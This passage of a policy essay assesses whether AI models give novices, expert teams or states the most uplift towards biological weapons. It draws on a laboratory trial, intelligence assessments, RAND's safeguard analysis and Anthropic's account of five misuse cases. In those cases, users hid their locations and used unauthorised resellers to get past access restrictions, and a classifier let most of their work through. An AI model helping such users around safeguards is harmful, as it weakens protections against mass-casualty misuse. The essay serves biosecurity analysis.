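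The laboratory trial cannot show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

The trial is more informative about absolute uplift. A rough calculation from the nine successes puts the effect of AI on the success rate between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, assumed a 10-point rise in the lone-actor scenario. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of that, at least for novices with eight weeks to learn. The tasks were also simpler than a real project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and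 nobody had to combine the separate tasks. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might practise using the models more seriously than a paid volunteer.

Newer models have since overtaken those in these experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the best ones had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the institute also found that these models still struggled to complete one design task from start to finish, and warned that controlled tests may not predict real-world work. More accurate models should remove some of the errors that held back the Active Site participants, but users may still have difficulty knowing what to ask. The trial is best read as a 2025 baseline,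 and the figure for current models is probably higher by an unknown amount.

### How many people want such a weapon?

Experiments with volunteers cannot measure intent, which critics think is the weakest part of the case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes most terrorist groups as technologically conservative. A failed experiment wastes money and can expose the group to the police, while familiar weapons work. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. Even a group as violent as the Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.02%.

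Terrorists adopt new technology once it is cheap and common, but they have so far used AI for familiar purposes. Indian investigators allege that a man linked to al-Qaida used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives before a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. CSIS expects AI to make less capable attackers modestly more competent, and expects few highly sophisticated attacks.

The brief makes an exception for cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death rather than political change. They have no supporters to lose, and the FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists". The objection about intent is therefore strong for established terrorist groups but much weaker for the lone actors who worry Righetti most.

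Righetti's estimate already assumes that attempts are very rare, with fewer than one a year per million capable people in every group. But this rate is a guess, and the estimated risk is proportional to it. If the true rate is a tenth of the assumed one, the true risk is also a tenth of the estimate, and the historical record is too thin to settle which rate is right. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the rate for people without a biology PhD. This is plausible if AI makes a project start to look feasible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

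Critics also object to how threats are prioritized. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, accept that concerns about AI-assisted bioterrorism may be valid, but object that hypothetical scenarios are crowding out existing threats, such as Russia's use of a chemical agent in Ukraine. They want a proper threat assessment before such scenarios drive policy, at a time when the US government has been closing the offices that employed specialists. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about equally important. These are reasonable arguments about where to spend money and attention, but they do not show that there are few would-be attackers.

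Security officials have become more worried. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He added that the outcome he feared had not yet happened, according to EconoTimes, and announced that MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre.

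McCallum may have access to secret intelligence, so his concern deserves some weight, but public accounts of his speech do not link the biological warning to individuals in particular. He also spoke about terrorists who want to use AI for reconnaissance and attack methods (Adler, *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, 2026) and about hostile states including Iran and Russia (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026).

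Two days later, Stephen Casper and colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major attack. It ends with nine predictions about how such a cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. The predictions are falsifiable, which partly answers the complaint about untested scenarios. Until events test them, they remain expert judgement about how an attack might happen, and they do not show how many people would attempt one.

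AI developers' records may eventually provide better evidence of intent. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic flagged five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications. The company did not claim that any of them meant harm. The same work can serve medicine or a weapon, so even a full record of what people ask an AI may not show what they intend.

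## The argument that states and expert teams gain most

Many volunteers in the laboratory trial could not turn a model's advice into results. Trained scientists with a working laboratory are better placed because they can recognise a bad answer, test a good one and go back to the model when something fails. On this view, AI saves such teams time on work they could already do, and may eventually let them do things nobody could do before. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of practical skill supports the first half of this argument.

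### How much room each actor has to improve

Moulange thinks AI is eroding the tacit-knowledge barrier and expects it to help people with intermediate skill most. A summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, describes an S-shaped curve relating expertise to the chance of success. The curve is almost flat for beginners, climbs steeply for people with real but incomplete skill, and flattens again for those who already have all the skill the task needs.

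Suppose AI adds the same amount of expertise for everyone. With invented numbers, it might raise a novice's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.7%, a moderately skilled team's from 38% to 62%, and a top state programme's from 98% to 99%. The novice gets the most relative uplift, the moderately skilled team gets by far the most absolute uplift, and the top programme gets almost none of either.

That last result holds only if the programme keeps doing what it already does well. A state that can make an established weapon may have a much smaller chance of making a new one, which would put it back on the steep part of the curve. Moulange worries about states because AI could help their programmes cause more harm than any past weapon could. But better designs would not fix poor organisation, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames for the Soviet failure with genetically engineered agents.

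### Biological design tools

Chatbots work mainly with text. They can explain a paper, suggest why an experiment failed or draft a plan. Biological design tools work with data such as protein or DNA sequences. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures, and other tools propose new proteins.

A design tool produces candidates, usually without an explanation that a beginner could follow. The user has to know which property to ask for, choose among the candidates, and make and test the chosen ones in a laboratory. Research teams do this routinely, but a novice might not be able to tell whether a design had worked.

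Better tools help such teams because fewer designs fail. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) gives success rates for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common task in drug research. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, also expects the team and budget needed to engineer a virus to keep shrinking. That is a reasonable extrapolation for the design stage, but less so for a weapon, which has to pass through many later stages where a better design may not help.

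Kaelber argues that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that used to take more expertise, but that it cannot invent entirely new ones, and that attackers would still need supplies they cannot easily make themselves. This position lies between two views that Kaelber rejects, the fear that AI will invent a virus that ends civilisation and the belief of some biologists that it will add nothing to what the best humans can do.

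The clearest demonstration so far appeared in *Science* in August 2026. Stanford researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked. Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that this took elite scientists, well-equipped laboratories and hundreds of designs, and that AI cannot yet design viruses that infect humans. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) also emphasizes how much manual laboratory work such projects still involve. For now, then, only expert teams can use these tools to produce a working virus.

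That advantage may shrink. Guerra expects that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software, could one day run the design tools for people who don't understand them. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Such an agent reduces the expertise needed at the computer but leaves the laboratory work, so it probably helps a small team with some training more than it helps a complete beginner.

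### Which states the United States suspects

In its annual report on arms control compliance, published in April 2025 and covering 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It described Russia's programme, which absorbed the Soviet one, as highly capable and able to support a range of military objectives. North Korea's is a dedicated national programme, and the department thinks the country has had some capability since at least the 1960s.

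The department is less certain about Iran and China. It believes that Iran has not given up its intention to do research for offensive purposes and could turn legitimate work into a weapons capability if its leaders demanded it. It does not know whether those leaders have ordered scientists to keep that option open. It says that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and that the United States cannot tell whether China ever eliminated it. Recent Chinese military research on toxins adds to the concern.

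Of the four assessments, only the one on China mentions AI. The department thinks China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with possible weapons applications, but probably cannot build complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. The department is judging what China could do with AI, not reporting that China has done it. The public version also leaves out most of the underlying intelligence, and the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 are a reason for caution.

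These suspicions do make states a more concrete threat than hypothetical terrorists. Arnold and Mauroni complain that US leaders paid little attention while Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran continued to develop and use unconventional weapons, which include chemical and nuclear ones. That is a reason to watch states regardless of AI, but it does not support the claim that AI helps states most, since Arnold and Mauroni deny that the threat from such weapons has become more complex or dangerous.

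### Why states might gain little

A state with an established programme already has most of what a chatbot could offer. It can hire specialists, train its own staff and pay for years of failed experiments. AI might save it some time and money, but a shortage of either rarely stops a government from building a weapon it badly wants.

States may also not want biological weapons very much. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argued that these weapons are so unwieldy and imprecise that states are unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term. A contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own soldiers and citizens, and governments, unlike some lone attackers, have to fear retaliation.

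These are good reasons to think that a state will seldom use such a weapon for mass killing. They apply less to assassination or sabotage, where a state may need only a small amount of poison and can hope to deny responsibility. South Africa's programme did that kind of work. The reasons would also be weaker if AI one day gave states weapons with more predictable effects, though that is still speculative.

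The threat of retaliation deters a government only if it expects to be identified as the attacker, and investigators may struggle to tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents, such as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, or stop a government scientist who decides to attack alone. A state programme that AI makes larger or more ambitious therefore adds some risk even if its leaders never order an attack.

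### Five cases from Anthropic

Until recently there was almost no public evidence of how such actors use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The users were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, and they had hidden their locations.

| Case | Who the user appeared to be | State link | What Claude did |
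|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists using an unauthorised platform | State-sponsored grant, with work planned at a military institute | Safeguards blocked help with the grant application; Claude later edited research outputs |
| 2 | A researcher planning work on a virus with pandemic potential | None specified | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing |
| 3 | A customer of an unauthorised reseller | Laboratory associated with a state | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
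| 4 | A researcher cataloguing natural toxins | State-supported research programme | Helped build the catalogue and software for designing related molecules |
| 5 | A researcher redesigning toxins by computer | National public research programme | Helped with several design projects and with progress reports |

*Summarised from Anthropic's account.*

Claude's help varied a good deal. In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards on Anthropic's better models limited the work to its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that help to be mainly clerical. Claude contributed more in the third case, supplying the central hypothesis and experimental design for a grant application as well as the text. This would clearly save a busy laboratory time, but the laboratory would still have to do the proposed work.

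None of the cases measures uplift as defined here, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. As professionals, they could have read the literature, asked colleagues or used another company's model. The cases do show that some trained people with laboratory access want this kind of help enough to break the rules to get it.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defence, thinks the cases are the work of state-sponsored developers. The links that Anthropic reported in four of the five make state sponsorship plausible. They don't show that the work was meant for weapons, because governments also pay for ordinary medical research. The fourth project's stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. In the fifth, the researcher told Claude to keep the progress reports vague about which toxins and proteins the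 work involved. That looks more suspicious, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as rivalry between laboratories.

Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm, but noted that they might not know the purpose of their own research, as most scientists in the Soviet programme's civilian arm did not. The historical point is fair, but it also makes the suspicion hard to disprove, because even a scientist's honest denial could be mistaken.

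Outsiders cannot check the cases either, because the company withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It did so partly because naming working scientists could expose them to harm. The company's account also supports its policy of restricting access by country and type of user, which is another reason for an independent review.

The cases are a poor guide to who misuses AI most often. Anthropic sees only its own users and chose these cases because they were notable. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not publish a similar count for individuals with no institution, so the two groups cannot be compared. Anthropic concluded that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

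### How developers decide whom to guard against

AI companies have to decide which users' gains should trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy has one threshold for help towards known weapons and another for help that would let expert-backed teams develop novel ones. The first matches the worry about individuals, who would struggle even to recreate an existing weapon, and the second matches the worry that teams that already have scientists could use AI to go beyond past programmes.

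Anthropic has changed its assessment of the second danger. It wrote that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, so it designed their safeguards mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. As a precaution, it released recent ones, notably Claude Fable 5, with limits on a much wider range of biological questions. The company is saying only that it cannot rule out that these models help experts build weapons, not that it has found they do.

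The fourth and fifth cases show why it matters which actor a safeguard is designed to stop. Anthropic's classifier, a program that screens requests, let most of the work in these cases through. The company says this was by design, because the classifier was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were scientists working on new molecules with possible medical uses. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably infer a scientist's intentions from the content of such requests, and that the safest course is to reserve the strongest biological capabilities for vetted users.

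Vetting should work well against individuals with no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. It is less reliable against a state, which can give its scientists respectable affiliations and plausible projects. And a chatbot company can only restrict its own products. Kaelber argues that stronger safeguards on chatbots probably won't prevent biological threats, because the most important tools for this kind of design are not chatbots. Guerra told Axios that openly available biological tools and data are more concerning than those that drug companies keep private.

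### Blocking and deterring

The same differences between actors appear in a report that Guerra and colleagues at RAND published in August 2026. It considers only attacks about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and focuses on preventing a release. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research is close to America's.

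The analysts found that attackers who are easier to block tend to be harder to deter. Governments and companies may be able to block a lone person with little training by cutting off information and materials, but such a person is hard to deter if driven by ideology. Outsiders can rarely block states, which have their own laboratories and specialists, but states are easier to deter because they have more to lose from being caught.

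Who gains most from AI affects what a government should fund first. If individuals gain most, the priority is to make the help they need harder to get. AI companies can refuse dangerous requests, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers' identities and compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences. Guerra wants the United States to make such checks compulsory, but accepts that some actors can grow biological material themselves or design a pathogen without AI. Lists of known threats also offer less protection against new designs, which are what an expert team would be most likely to produce.

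If states gain most, the priority is to convince their leaders that an attack would fail or that others would trace it to them. This requires early detection of outbreaks, forensic methods that can identify the source of an engineered virus, and vaccines and treatments that arrive quickly enough to limit the damage. Strategists call this last approach deterrence by denial. Guerra argues that it works only if governments demonstrate this ability in public, for instance by containing natural outbreaks abroad.

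In the formula for added risk, blocking mainly lowers an attacker's chance of success, and deterrence lowers the chance that anyone attacks. Rapid response also reduces the harm from a successful attack, so it is worth having whether AI helps states or non-state actors more. Kaelber reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument, that if AI mostly helps people alter existing viruses, the best defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

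The division between blocking and deterring is not absolute. The State Department found that China probably depends on Western innovation for complex equipment, which suggests that export controls could slow even a large state. A well-funded group with an extreme ideology would be harder to deal with than a novice or a government, because it might be skilled enough to get around the blocks and fear punishment too little to be deterred. Aum Shinrikyo had the money and the ideology, but not enough skill. If Moulange is right that AI helps people in the middle most, such groups deserve more attention than their small number suggests.

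RAND's analysts therefore recommend nine overlapping measures, so that an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by another. They also want AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to share warning signs, since each may see only a harmless-looking part of a project. But several measures would be less effective if the United States acted alone, and Guerra calls for cooperation with China, although China is one of the countries the United States suspects. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build, so governments that want them in time will have to start before anyone knows for certain which actors AI helps most.
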